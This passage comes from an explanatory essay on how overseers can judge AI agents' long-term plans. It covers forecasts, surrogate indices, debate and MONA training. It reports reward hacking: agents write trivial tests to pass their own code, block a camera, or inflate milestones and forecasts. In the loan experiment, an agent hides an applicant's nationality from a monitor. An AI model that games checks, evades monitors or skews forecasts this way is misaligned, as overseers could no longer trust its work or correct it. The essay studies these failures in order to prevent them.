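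But the study included only 24 AI ideas, so the true correlation for effectiveness could plausibly be anywhere from −0.25 to 0.54. Each project's final score also came from only four or five reviewers, and noisy scores make a correlation look weaker than it is. The study is therefore stronger evidence that experts overrated the AI ideas than that their ratings had no predictive value.

Si and colleagues also looked at why the scores changed. Many of the raters had assumed that the experiments would succeed, and one wrote that the outcome was hard to predict and that the score depended entirely on it. Reviewers of the finished work could see how well the method performed. They also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs, which the earlier raters had almost entirely overlooked. The researchers who carried out the ideas had made about three changes to each, mostly to details of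 the experiments. In six AI ideas, they replaced a planned human evaluation with an automatic one, but excluding those six didn't change the conclusions.

A year-long plan should be harder to judge than a three-month project, particularly for a busy manager who isn't an expert. But people do research because they don't know how it will turn out, while companies have been repairing backup procedures for decades, so an overseer could probably judge the repair better than these experts judged new prompting methods.

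### Predicting which of two ideas will win

Choosing between two ideas might be easier than scoring one. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from published papers, removed the results, and asked which method had done better on most of several standard tests. They recruited 25 experts in language-model research, and five of them judged each of 45 pairs from their own specialities.

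The majority of the five experts was right on 22 of 45 pairs of proposals (48.9%), no better than tossing a coin. Even a team of the best performer on each topic, picked after the results were known, was right only 60% of the time. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair and might have done better with more time.

Wen, Si and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a program that finds and summarises related papers. It got 29 of the same 45 pairs right (64.4%), seven more than the experts. That difference could be luck, but the system also got 77% right on a set of 1,585 pairs, each of which included an idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

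Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52%, which Wen, Si and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. But they showed the model each pair in both orders and counted it as wrong if its two answers disagreed, so guessing at random separately for each order would score only 25%. The untrained models may therefore have done better than guessing, although still much worse than the trained one.

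A reviewer judging a real plan has no published results on its outcome. The closest test of this situation used 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas that researchers had carried out. The trained system got 21 pairs right (63.6%). Random guessing would get at least 21 right about 8% of the time.

An overseer would have trouble using this system because it gives a verdict without reasons. When the researchers trained it to write out its reasoning first, accuracy fell to 48%. It also relies somewhat on surface features. The researchers tested 289 features, such as whether an idea was specialised for one task. Accuracy averaged 81% when the winning idea had more of the feature and 68.5% when it had less. The researchers suggest using the system as a reward for models that generate ideas, but a model trained that way could learn to add those features whether or not they improved the ideas.

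*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models, with 8 billion parameters, to make the same kind of comparison. All of this work predicts only which idea will win. An overseer dividing a budget also needs numerical forecasts of how much better the winning idea will do.

### Training plans against a checklist

Some developers grade a plan against a rubric, a list of things a good plan should contain, instead of predicting whether the plan will work. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) used one language model to extract a research goal and ten requirements from each of several thousand published papers. A second model saw only the goal and wrote a plan. A fixed copy of the second model then graded the plan using the requirements.

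The grader counted a requirement as met only if that part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting effort. The reward was

$$\frac{\text{requirements met}}{\text{requirements in total}} - \text{penalty},$$

where the penalty was 1 if the plan ran over 750 words or ignored the required format. Without a limit, training had produced longer and longer plans, since a longer plan is more likely to touch on each requirement.

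Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from the original and the trained model for 100 research goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons and expected it to lead to better results in 73%, but they found it more feasible in only 36%. They also rated 84% of the requirements as necessary for a good plan.

Nobody carried out the plans. The study by Si and colleagues is a reason for caution, because its experts also expected better results from the ideas whose scores later fell the most.

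The grader became less reliable as training continued. Its scores kept rising, but after about 120 training steps a stronger model no longer rated the plans as improving. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have misled the grader. The grader also rated the plans as increasingly economical, while the stronger model rated them as less so. Goel and colleagues therefore used the trained model from step 100. An overseer at the booking company could use a second grader in the same way if she had one that was harder to mislead.

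Even a group of the strongest models agreed only modestly with human experts. On whether plans met the requirements, their Cohen's kappa was 0.297, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is enough to compare two models over hundreds of plans, but too little to rely on for a single plan.

A rubric can also reward a plan for repeating the question. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *PaperGym* that developers often take the question's goal and the rubric's requirements from the same part of a paper, so a model can earn reward by paraphrasing the question. They instead take the goal from the paper's background and the requirements from its methods and experiments. They report that leakage of the requirements into the question is then 3.7%, compared with 12% to 34% in existing datasets.

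If the company asked for "a plan to reduce outages without interrupting service" and then checked whether the plan does that, an agent could pass by claiming that it does. A better check would be whether the plan includes restoring the database from a backup on a spare machine. But whoever writes that check must already know what good plans contain.

### Critics and debate on one claim

An overseer who can't find the flaws in a plan might still recognise them when they are pointed out. One way to do this is to use a critic, a model whose task is to find flaws. Another is to hold a debate, in which two models argue for and against a claim in front of a judge, and each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

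Suppose the booking system had 24 outages last year, or two a month, and the agent proposes a set of repairs in January. It claims that "these repairs will halve outages by autumn". On its own, the overseer can do little with this claim except decide whether it sounds plausible. A debate would break it into smaller claims, some of which she can check:

1. The agent has to give a reason. It says that 14 of last year's 24 outages came from database faults that the repairs would remove.
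2. The critic reads the incident reports and objects that six of those 14 outages had a different cause, an expired security certificate.
3. The overseer reads those six reports and finds that the critic is right. The repairs would have prevented only eight outages, a third of the total.
4. The agent adds automatic renewal of certificates to the plan, which brings the number back to 14.
5. The critic objects that 20 new clinics will join in June and that heavier use causes more outages. The agent answers that the repaired database can handle the load.

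By the third step, the overseer has settled a dispute about 24 outages by reading six reports. She can't settle the fifth step this way, because no record from last year shows how the repaired system will behave with 20 more clinics. She could order a load test, which would give her evidence on part of the question. She would still be uncertain about what else will change by autumn, and neither debater has evidence about that either.

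Even the autumn count might not show who was right. Suppose that outages occur at random, with an average of six over the three autumn months if the repairs do nothing and three if they halve the rate. Four or more outages would still follow successful repairs about 35% of the time, and three or fewer would follow useless repairs about 15% of the time. In January, a judge can reasonably give only a probability.

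Critics should help most with flaws that are already visible in the proposal. In the study by Si and colleagues, for example, one AI idea relied on a dataset that doesn't exist, and another on two collections of text that lacked the information the experiment needed. A critic with a search engine could have found both flaws before anyone spent 100 hours on the work, but it couldn't have found out how well the methods would perform.

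The main unresolved dispute in the comments on Wentworth's post is how easily people recognise a flaw once someone has shown it to them. One commenter had looked at entries to a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and reported that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly when someone pointed them out. Wentworth cited juries, which are notoriously unreliable even though they hear lawyers attack each other's arguments. Another commenter answered that juries may misunderstand or ignore the legal criteria.

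Objections to a long-term plan are harder to demonstrate than objections to software. If the overseer doubts that a program has a security hole, a critic can show her by breaking in. But a critic who warns in January that a plan will cause trouble in June can't demonstrate the problem yet, so the overseer may not be able to tell whether the objection is correct or only persuasive.

If a critic raises no objections, that is also weak evidence that a plan is sound. If a plan has five flaws and the critic has an independent 80% chance of finding each one, it will find all five only about a third of the time. It will do worse if it shares the agent's training and therefore misses the same kinds of flaws.

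Human debates about such questions are not encouraging. A commenter on Wentworth's comparison of his views with Christiano's observed that the nearest thing we have to AIs debating the future of AI is the debate among alignment researchers, who have struggled to agree. The commenter expected Christiano to reply that superhuman debaters would do better. They might, if people disagree because they argue badly, but they couldn't supply evidence that doesn't exist yet.

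## Can early indicators or forecasts stand in for the final result?

An overseer who can't wait a year for results can use measurements from the first few weeks or ask for a forecast. Early measurements are reasonably good substitutes for the final result if they predicted it in similar past cases and if the plan affects it only through them. An agent rewarded for good early measurements can break the second condition by improving the measurements without improving the result. A forecaster can consider factors absent from past cases, but the overseer can score the forecast only if she carries out the plan.

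### Predicting the final result from past cases

A surrogate is an early measurement used to estimate a later result, such as tumour size in a trial of a drug meant to prolong life. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several surrogates into one prediction. They start from past cases with known final results, and estimate the average final result $Y$ for each combination of early measurements $S$ and starting characteristics $X$:

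$$\mu(s,x) = E[Y \mid S=s, X=x].$$

This average is the surrogate index. To estimate a new method's effect on the final result before that result is in, researchers calculate the index for every case in the trial. They then subtract the average index for cases without the method from the average for cases with it.

The estimate is right if three assumptions hold. Unconfoundedness means that, among cases with the same starting characteristics, the choice of method is as good as random, which a randomised trial guarantees. Surrogacy means that once we know a case's early measurements and starting characteristics, knowing which method it received doesn't help us predict its final result. The method must therefore affect the result only through the early measurements. Comparability means that the same early measurements go with the same final results in the trial as in the past cases. A World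 Bank blog post gives the example of estimating the long-term effect of job training in Guatemala from employment records in Mexico, where comparability is doubtful.

### When the agent learns to pass the milestone

Suppose the booking company checks each of its agent's projects against a milestone after six weeks. Past projects that passed were worth 80 on average after a year, and those that failed were worth 30. A new method raises the pass rate from 40% to 60%. The index is $0.4 \times 80 + 0.6 \times 30 = 50$ for the old method and $0.6 \times 80 + 0.4 \times 30 = 60$ for the new one, so the predicted gain is 10.

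But suppose the agent has only learned to pass the milestone. Out of every 100 projects, 20 that would have failed now pass but are still worth 30. The 60 passing projects are worth about 63 on average, but the average over all 100 is still 50, so the true gain is zero.

Surrogacy broke. Passing projects are worth 80 under the old method and 63 under the new one, so the method still matters once the overseer knows the milestone result. Comparability fails as a consequence, because passing projects in a trial of both methods are worth only 70 on average, compared with 80 in the past. Athey and colleagues derive a formula that divides the error between the two assumptions. With the milestone as the only surrogate, the true effect minus the estimate is

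$$E\left[(\mu_1-\mu_0)\,\frac{\rho_S(1-\rho_S)}{\rho(1-\rho)}\right] + E\left[(\mu_E-\mu_O)\,\frac{\rho_S-\rho}{\rho(1-\rho)}\right].$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average values under the new and old methods for a given milestone result, and $\mu_E$ and $\mu_O$ are the averages in the trial and in the past. The share of trial projects that use the new method is $\rho$, and $\rho_S$ is that share among projects with a given milestone result. If half of the trial's projects use the new method, half of all projects pass, and 60% of those use the new method. The first term is then

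$$0.5 \times (63.3 - 80) \times \frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{0.25} = -8,$$

and the second is

$$0.5 \times (70-80) \times \frac{0.6-0.5}{0.25} = -2.$$

Failing projects add nothing, since they are worth 30 in every group. The two terms account for the whole error of 10.

Comparability can also fail on its own, without the agent gaming anything. If the market has changed and passing projects are now worth only 55 under either method, the new method gains 5 instead of 10.

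Surrogacy can also fail without gaming. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out that a hidden factor that affects both the early and late results makes estimates too high. Perhaps past projects passed the milestone because the clinic's staff were cooperative, and cooperative clinics were also more profitable. Then getting an uncooperative clinic past the milestone wouldn't make its project worth 80. In the worst case, the early measurement improves while the final result gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) extends the method to some cases with hidden factors.

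Athey and colleagues recommend using several surrogates at once. Clicks on an advertisement may predict purchases when the advertisement is informative, but clickbait attracts clicks from people who won't buy. Also measuring how long people stay on the website reduces the error. The booking company could also add an unannounced test that restores the database from a backup. This would expose an agent that had learned only to pass the milestone, at least until further training taught it to pass the restore test too.

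### A test on nine years of employment records

Athey and colleagues tested the index on GAIN, a Californian programme of the 1980s that helped people on welfare find work. A randomised trial in Riverside had assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, and researchers had followed both groups for 36 quarters. The programme raised the average quarterly employment rate over those nine years by 6.4 percentage points.

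Athey and colleagues set aside the late results for Riverside and tried to estimate them from the early ones, using 13,725 people in three other places as past cases. They compared the index with a naive estimate, which assumes that the average effect so far will last.

| Quarters of early data | Naive estimate (points) | Surrogate index (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
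| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

After a year and a half, the index was almost exactly right, while the naive estimate was nearly twice as high as it should have been. Riverside urged people to take any job they could find, which raised employment quickly, but the effect later faded.

Athey and colleagues had the late results, so they could also test the assumptions. Surrogacy clearly failed with three or fewer quarters of data but appeared to hold with six quarters. Comparability failed even with six, though the discrepancy was only about one percentage point, too small to make the estimate unreliable.

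The forecast depends heavily on its assumptions. Without the surrogacy assumption, six quarters of data are compatible with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points, so they don't show whether the programme helped. An overseer who has to decide after six weeks can't test the assumptions, because that requires the long-term results she is waiting for. Athey and colleagues therefore propose a public library of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies. A library for AI agents would need frequent checking, since each new model may pass a milestone in a different way.

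### What online platforms have learned

Companies that run websites and apps test most changes for days or weeks but care about what users do over months. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. The experts agreed that effects rarely change sign between the short and long run. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision made after two weeks would have matched the decision made after two months.

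Two months is still short compared with the horizon of the backup repair, and some longer tests did show reversals. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed without some of its quality checks, such as the clickbait filter. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When Facebook stopped sending irrelevant notifications, people spent less time on the site at first but more after a year. The harm from poor quality, like the harm from neglected repairs, builds up slowly.

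The experts also found it hard to improve on the simplest surrogate, the short-run effect on the outcome of interest, which is essentially the naive estimate that did so badly in Riverside. But the platforms mostly test whether a change is good or bad, and the naive estimate for Riverside had the right sign. An overseer deciding whether to keep a plan may need only the sign. She also needs to know the size of the effect if she is dividing effort between repairs and features or setting a reward.

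*Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) reports that, from the second month, a surrogate index gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy based on the index detectably beat the existing policy, but one chosen to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did not.

One expert at the workshop described how a team can spoil a surrogate metric. A company notices that users who are active after 7 days are usually still active after 60, so a team sends everyone a notification every 7 days. Activity on day 7 rises, but it no longer predicts activity on day 60. Reinforcement learning can produce such tricks without anyone intending it.

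Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a company can't validate a surrogate without running some long experiments. The booking company could follow a random sample of projects for the full year and compare their value with the index. If project values have a standard deviation of 25, the average of 25 projects has a standard error of 5. The false gain of 10 in the milestone example would then equal two standard errors. This works only if the company keeps the sample random. Platforms usually stop tests whose early results are very good or very bad, so they know little about what such changes do later. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026), a collaboration with the delivery company DoorDash, tries to infer long-term effects by analyzing data from many existing experiments together.

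### Updating the estimate as results arrive

An overseer can use several early results rather than rely on one milestone. *Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) studies podcast recommendations, where success means that people keep listening over 60 days. This is a bandit problem, in which someone repeatedly chooses among options while learning what each is worth. The paper's method updates an estimate of each podcast's long-term value as partial results arrive.

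Suppose the booking company believes that a repair method is worth 50 a year, with a standard deviation of 20. A measurement after two months, with an error of the same size, suggests 80. If errors follow a bell curve, the company should weight each number by the inverse of its variance. The estimate becomes 65, with a standard deviation of 14. After six months a better measurement, with an error of 10, suggests 40, and the estimate becomes

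$$\frac{65/200 + 40/100}{1/200 + 1/100} \approx 48,$$

with a standard deviation of 8. To choose a method for the next clinic, the company could draw a random value from its current beliefs about each method and pick the highest. Methods that look good then get more use, and uncertain ones still get an occasional trial.

If the agent has learned to inflate the two-month measurement, later measurements can correct the estimate, provided the agent can't inflate those too. But the calculation relies on past cases to determine the size of each measurement's error, so it has the same weakness as the surrogate index. The company also has far fewer past projects to learn from than a podcast service has listeners.

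### Scoring a forecast

For a new kind of plan there may be no past cases to learn from. The overseer can still ask for a forecast, such as the probability that the clinics lose no data this year if the agent carries out its repairs. To encourage honest answers, she can use a scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability $p$ and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes the probability is $q$ expects a score of

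$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $p = q$. With a belief of 70%, an honest report has an expected score of 0.21, and exaggerating to 90% raises it to 0.25.

A prediction market gives a similar incentive. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay one dollar if the event happens, so the price serves as a probability. When the question is what would happen under a certain plan, the organisers refund everyone if the plan isn't carried out. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* notes that these conditional markets are awkward to run and attract few customers, whereas anyone can ask an AI forecaster such a question.

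### The path not taken

Honest reporting stops being the best strategy when the overseer uses forecasts to choose between plans. Suppose a forecaster is scored by squared error, where lower is better, and believes that plan A has a 50% chance of success and plan B a 10% chance. If the forecaster reports this, the overseer chooses A, and the expected score is 0.25. If the forecaster instead reports 5% for A and 10% for B, the overseer chooses B, and the expected score drops to 0.09 because B's failure is easy to predict. The false forecast for A is never scored because A is not carried out.

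She could fix this by choosing at random, so that she takes the plan with the lower forecast 5% of the time, and dividing each score by the probability of choosing that plan. The score for the rarely chosen plan is then multiplied by 20. On average, each forecast has the same weight whichever plan she prefers, so there is no longer anything to gain by lying about A. But she must carry out the apparently worse plan one time in 20, which may be acceptable for small repairs but hardly for the only booking system the clinics have.

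Even an honest forecast can mislead the overseer about what an action causes, a second problem that random choice would solve. Suppose half of all software systems have bad code. Repairs cut yearly outages from 20 to 12 in those systems, and from 6 to 4 in the others. Companies repair 80% of the bad systems and 20% of the good ones. Repaired systems then average 10.4 outages and unrepaired ones 8.8, so a correct conditional forecast makes repairs look harmful. The overseer wants to know how repairs would change outages in the same system.

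*The AI Forecasting Agenda* suggests that AI could come close to answering causal questions by making many conditional forecasts that hold other relevant facts fixed. About a year before that essay, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The institute is now testing AI systems on a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what happens.

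### How accurate are forecasts a year or more ahead?

Forecasts generally become less accurate the further ahead they look, but they can still be informative about a year out. A 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, described in Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, compared ordinary forecasters with superforecasters, people with exceptional records. Superforecasters were as reliable at telling which events would happen 300 days ahead as ordinary forecasters were at 60 days.

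There is much less evidence about longer periods. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reviews old forecasts of ten years or more but draws few lessons from them, partly because many were too vague to score. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) examines forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes in national borders. Accuracy also fell faster on topics where expertise had given no advantage in the short run. A forecaster's short-range record is therefore somewhat useful for judging long-range forecasts, though Tetlock and colleagues chose subjects that change slowly, which made the task easier.

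Subject expertise doesn't always make forecasts more accurate, even over a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that people answered in 2022 and that resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate.

*The promises and pitfalls of long-term forecasting* reports that participants in the same tournament were asked to predict one another's views on outcomes decades away. These predictions can be scored immediately, but the scoring rewards agreement even when the group is wrong. Forecasts of milestones are a better compromise. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, records predictions such as the chance that a project will reach its first milestone within a year, and scores them later.

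### AI forecasters and people in 2026

AI systems can probably now forecast short-range public questions as well as very good human forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's benchmark. On 5 September 2026, an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament, for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

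The claim of parity depends on human forecasts from 2024, which the institute extrapolates to the present. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that superforecasters do better in teams, but the ones who made those forecasts worked largely alone and updated little. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of tests by Metaculus, reports that teams of professional forecasters beat teams of the best bots in all four quarterly comparisons, the last of which was in mid-2025, before the latest models. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, compares recent tournament wins to exhibition results rather than strict head-to-head tests.

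The booking company should expect less accurate forecasts than these results suggest. On some ForecastBench questions, forecasters see the current price on a prediction market. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the 527 forecasters tested beat that price, after allowing for the number of tests. According to Good Judgment, forecasts by an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. No prediction market covers the clinics' outages, so an AI forecaster would have no price to copy.

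Nobody knows how well AI models can forecast events many years ahead. Researchers could test a model on past events, but the outcomes may be in its training data or turn up in a search. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites evidence that models can't reliably ignore such information when told to. The outcome of a plan that agents will run for a year also depends on how capable next year's agents are, and both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

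### A forecaster with the agent's errors or interests

The cheapest forecaster is another copy of the agent, but it is likely to repeat the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent considers 100 plans that are all worth 50, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 10. It proposes the plan that looks best, which it will rate at about 75. A second forecaster with equally large errors will on average rate that plan at

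$$50 + 25r,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between their errors. An independent forecaster gives about 50 and exposes the mistake. One with a correlation of 0.8 gives 70 and appears to confirm the agent's estimate.

Averaging forecasts from more copies of the same model hardly reduces the error, because the copies tend to make the same mistakes. If each forecast has error variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two have correlation $r$, the average of $n$ forecasts has error variance $\sigma^2\left(r + (1-r)/n\right)$. Averaging ten forecasts leaves 82% of the variance of a single forecast when the correlation is 0.8, compared with 28% when it is 0.2. Builders of forecasting bots therefore combine models from different companies, and *AI forecasting in 2026* describes some who added a model because its errors differed from the others'. Consistent errors are also a problem if developers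 use a forecaster to reward an agent's individual steps, since training will favour whatever the forecaster overrates.

A forecaster that gains when the overseer adopts the plan has a reason to exaggerate, and scoring limits this only if the score counts for enough. Suppose each point of probability it adds is worth $b$ to the forecaster, its Brier score has weight $k$, and the chance that anyone ever scores the forecast is $\pi$, whatever it reports. It does best by reporting

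$$p = q + \frac{b}{2k\pi}.$$

With $b = 0.04$ and $k = 1$, a forecaster that believes the probability is 50% reports 52% if scoring is certain. If only one forecast in ten gets scored, because companies cancel plans or replace models before the results arrive, it reports 70%. The overseer can also ask for forecasts of what she will see at the next checkpoint, which are more likely to be scored. But this gives the forecaster a reason to be honest only about the checkpoint, and an agent that has learned to pass the checkpoint would make those forecasts come true.

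## Can an agent be trained on approval of each step instead of on results?

A forecast can also serve as the reward in training. After each step, the overseer predicts how useful that step will be later, and training uses this prediction, called an approval reward, without waiting to see whether it comes true. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) found that agents trained on approval rewards avoided certain tricks that agents trained on results had learned, even though the overseer couldn't detect those tricks. But agents trained this way miss good strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee.

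### From approval-directed agents to MONA

In 2014, Paul Christiano described "approval-directed agents", which take the action their overseer would rate most highly instead of the action that leads to the best measured result. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues proposed process supervision, in which graders score each step of a solution as well as the final answer. In a mathematics problem, for example, a grader can mark the line that contains the mistake. Lightman and colleagues studied process supervision further in 2023.

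Under process supervision, results can still shape the earlier steps, because developers often use ordinary RL, which credits an early step for rewards that arrive later. The agent then learns steps that look good to the grader and set up a high final score. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a bad strategy can survive this training and become harder to detect.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because each step gets credit only for its own reward. The approval is non-myopic because the overseer looks ahead when she sets that reward.

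The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking. Reward hacking means earning high reward through behaviour that the designer would reject if they understood it. A single-step hack needs only one action, such as writing a misleading sentence in a report, while a multi-step hack needs several actions that earn the reward only in combination. In the booking system, the agent might change the outage counter in February so that it ignores failures shorter than ten minutes. From March it could stop fixing short failures and build more features instead. Its reviews would improve, but neither step would have achieved this alone.

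### What the agent is trained to maximise

At step $i$, ordinary RL favours the action with the highest expected value of

$$r_i + \sum_{j=i+1}^{T} d^{\,j-i}\, r_j,$$

where $r_j$ is the reward at step $j$, $T$ is the last step and $d$ is the discount factor. MONA drops the sum over later steps and favours the action with the highest

$$r^I_i + r^A_i.$$

Here $r^I_i$ is the immediate reward from the task, which is often zero until the work is finished, and $r^A_i$ is the overseer's approval.

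Suppose an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program, and its score for the program depends on passing those tests. Thorough tests score 0.90 and lead to a program that scores 0.60. Trivial tests score 0.85, because each is correct even though it checks little, and lead to a program that scores 1.00. Without discounting, ordinary RL adds the two scores, so it favours the trivial tests ($0.85 + 1.00 = 1.85$) over the thorough ones ($0.90 + 0.60 = 1.50$). MONA compares only the scores for the tests, 0.90 and 0.85, so it favours the thorough ones.

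Under ordinary RL, the overseer could prevent the hack only by scoring the trivial tests below 0.50, and she would do that only if she recognised how bad they were. Under MONA, she only has to score them a little lower than the thorough tests, even if she doesn't know that anyone could exploit them.

A developer could in principle get the same behaviour from ordinary RL by subtracting from each step's reward the advantage that step creates for later ones. With no discounting, the thorough tests would then earn $0.90 - 0.60 = 0.30$ and the trivial ones $0.85 - 1.00 = -0.15$. Adding the later scores brings the totals back to 0.90 and 0.85. MONA has the same effect without requiring an estimate of that advantage.

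Theorem 3.1 in Farquhar and colleagues' paper states the difference between ordinary RL and MONA in terms of incentives. An agent has a control incentive over something if it could get more reward by controlling it directly. In a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, a control incentive exists exactly when a path runs from the agent's action, through the thing in question, to a reward that counts towards that action. Under ordinary RL, changing the outage counter in February affects what the overseer sees in March, and March's reward counts towards the February action. Under MONA, the change still affects March, but March's reward no longer counts towards the February action. The agent therefore has a control incentive over the immediate effect of its action and the reward for it, but over nothing later.

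That still leaves an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current step. The theorem also describes only what training rewards, so it can't guarantee what a trained agent will want.

Developers can choose a compromise between the two methods by letting each action take credit for the next few rewards. With a horizon of $M$ steps, numbered here so that $M = 1$ gives MONA, training maximises the expected value of

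$$\sum_{j=i}^{i+M-1} d^{\,j-i}\, r^I_j + r^A_{i+M-1}.$$

The approval at the end of the window stands in for everything that happens after it. Rewards beyond the window get no weight, whereas discounting only reduces their weight.

When $M$ is above 1, rewards beyond the agent's current window still affect which action is best now. This is because the agent's next action has its own window, which reaches one step further, so those rewards affect what the agent will do next. A longer window also doesn't always bring more reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead happens to start down the better path and earns 91, the best possible total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

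### Three experiments

The programming experiment followed the pattern of the tests example. The agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model from 2024. Each episode, or attempt at a task, had two steps. The agent first wrote ten tests for a programming problem, and a fixed copy of the same model scored them for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The agent then wrote a program, and its reward was the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. Separate tests, not used in training, measured whether the program worked.

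Both training methods used the same scores and differed only in whether the program's score also counted towards the choice of tests. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method ten times. Agents trained with ordinary RL earned more reward than the MONA agents but did worse on the separate tests, because they had learned to write easy tests and programs that did little more than pass them. In an interview with Filan, Lindner, one of the paper's authors, gave the example of an agent that tests a counting function only on an empty list, then writes a program that always returns zero. The MONA agents had also tried easy tests during training, so they didn't avoid the hack merely because they never came across it.

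In this experiment, the score for the tests counted only a tenth as much as the score for the program. Even if thorough tests got a perfect score and trivial ones got zero, the difference would be just 0.1, too little to offset the advantage of 0.40 in the next step in the invented example. Scoring each step can therefore have almost no effect on what an agent learns if later rewards are large enough.

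The result depends on the grader preferring thorough tests, at least slightly. Filan asked why MONA agents didn't write trivial tests, since those are also correct. Lindner answered that the grader's instructions mentioned only correctness, but that the grader probably favored thorough tests too. He said that if it had scored trivial and thorough tests equally, nothing in training would have pushed the agent away from trivial ones, though he doubted that the model would start out writing them. The team didn't run that version. Lindner considers the imperfect grader a fair model of a person who finds a set of tests odd but can't say exactly what is wrong with it.

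The agent was also artificially weak. Gemini was already so good at these problems that training would hardly have improved it, so Farquhar and colleagues told it in the prompt that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. They believe this affected learning in subtle ways.

The experiment on loans tested whether an agent would evade a monitor. The agent summarised a loan application and then made its decision from the summary alone. It was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The researchers built the data so that using nationality would earn a perfect score, while the best legitimate rule would be right 70% of the time. The agent trained with ordinary RL scored above 70% without alerting the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, its decisions changed, so the summaries must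 have conveyed nationality in a way the monitor didn't detect. The MONA agent did about as well as the legitimate rule, and changing the nationality did not affect its decisions.

This second experiment shows that if developers who don't use MONA reward an agent for both its results and a monitor's verdict, training can teach the agent to get past the monitor. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

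Episodes longer than two steps were too difficult to set up with a language model, so the researchers used a simple simulated world, a four-by-four grid. An agent has to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The agent gains 1 for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for any other move. If it pushes one box in with ten moves, it scores about 0.9. If it uses 20 moves to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in, it scores about 1.8.

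Here the approval was calculated from how well an agent that behaved as intended could do from each position. With a horizon of one step, the agent pushed in a single box. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but even with large errors it performed well without hacking at some horizons. When blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more moves, longer horizons were safe. In a real system nobody knows how many steps the shortest hack takes, so Farquhar and colleagues advise a cautious guess.

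One version of the experiment started with an agent that always blocked the camera. MONA training removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the task from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changes what the agent gains from hacking, rather than only keeping it from discovering the hack.

Oversight was unusually easy in the grid because the approval came from a solution already known to be right. The language-model experiments had an imperfect overseer but only two steps. Neither setup closely resembles a year of running the booking system, where the overseer would have to judge many steps without knowing the right solution.

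### When approval depends on what happens next

The hack returned on the loan task when Farquhar and colleagues based approval on a trial run. In this setup, after the agent writes its summary or its tests, a frozen copy of the model, one that training no longer changes, finishes the task, and the copy's score serves as the approval. The agent then can't make arrangements with its own future self, but it learned to write summaries that led the frozen copy to use nationality without any open mention of it.

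The invented scores show why. If a frozen copy writes the program, it will also find trivial tests easier to pass. Approval for the trivial tests then includes the 1.00 that the copy earns, so the comparison is once again 1.85 against 1.50. The agent is still trained on one step at a time, but the reward for that step now includes the later result.

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

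| Basis of the approval | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how well she could finish the task herself after this step | The agent can't learn plans that she couldn't carry out |
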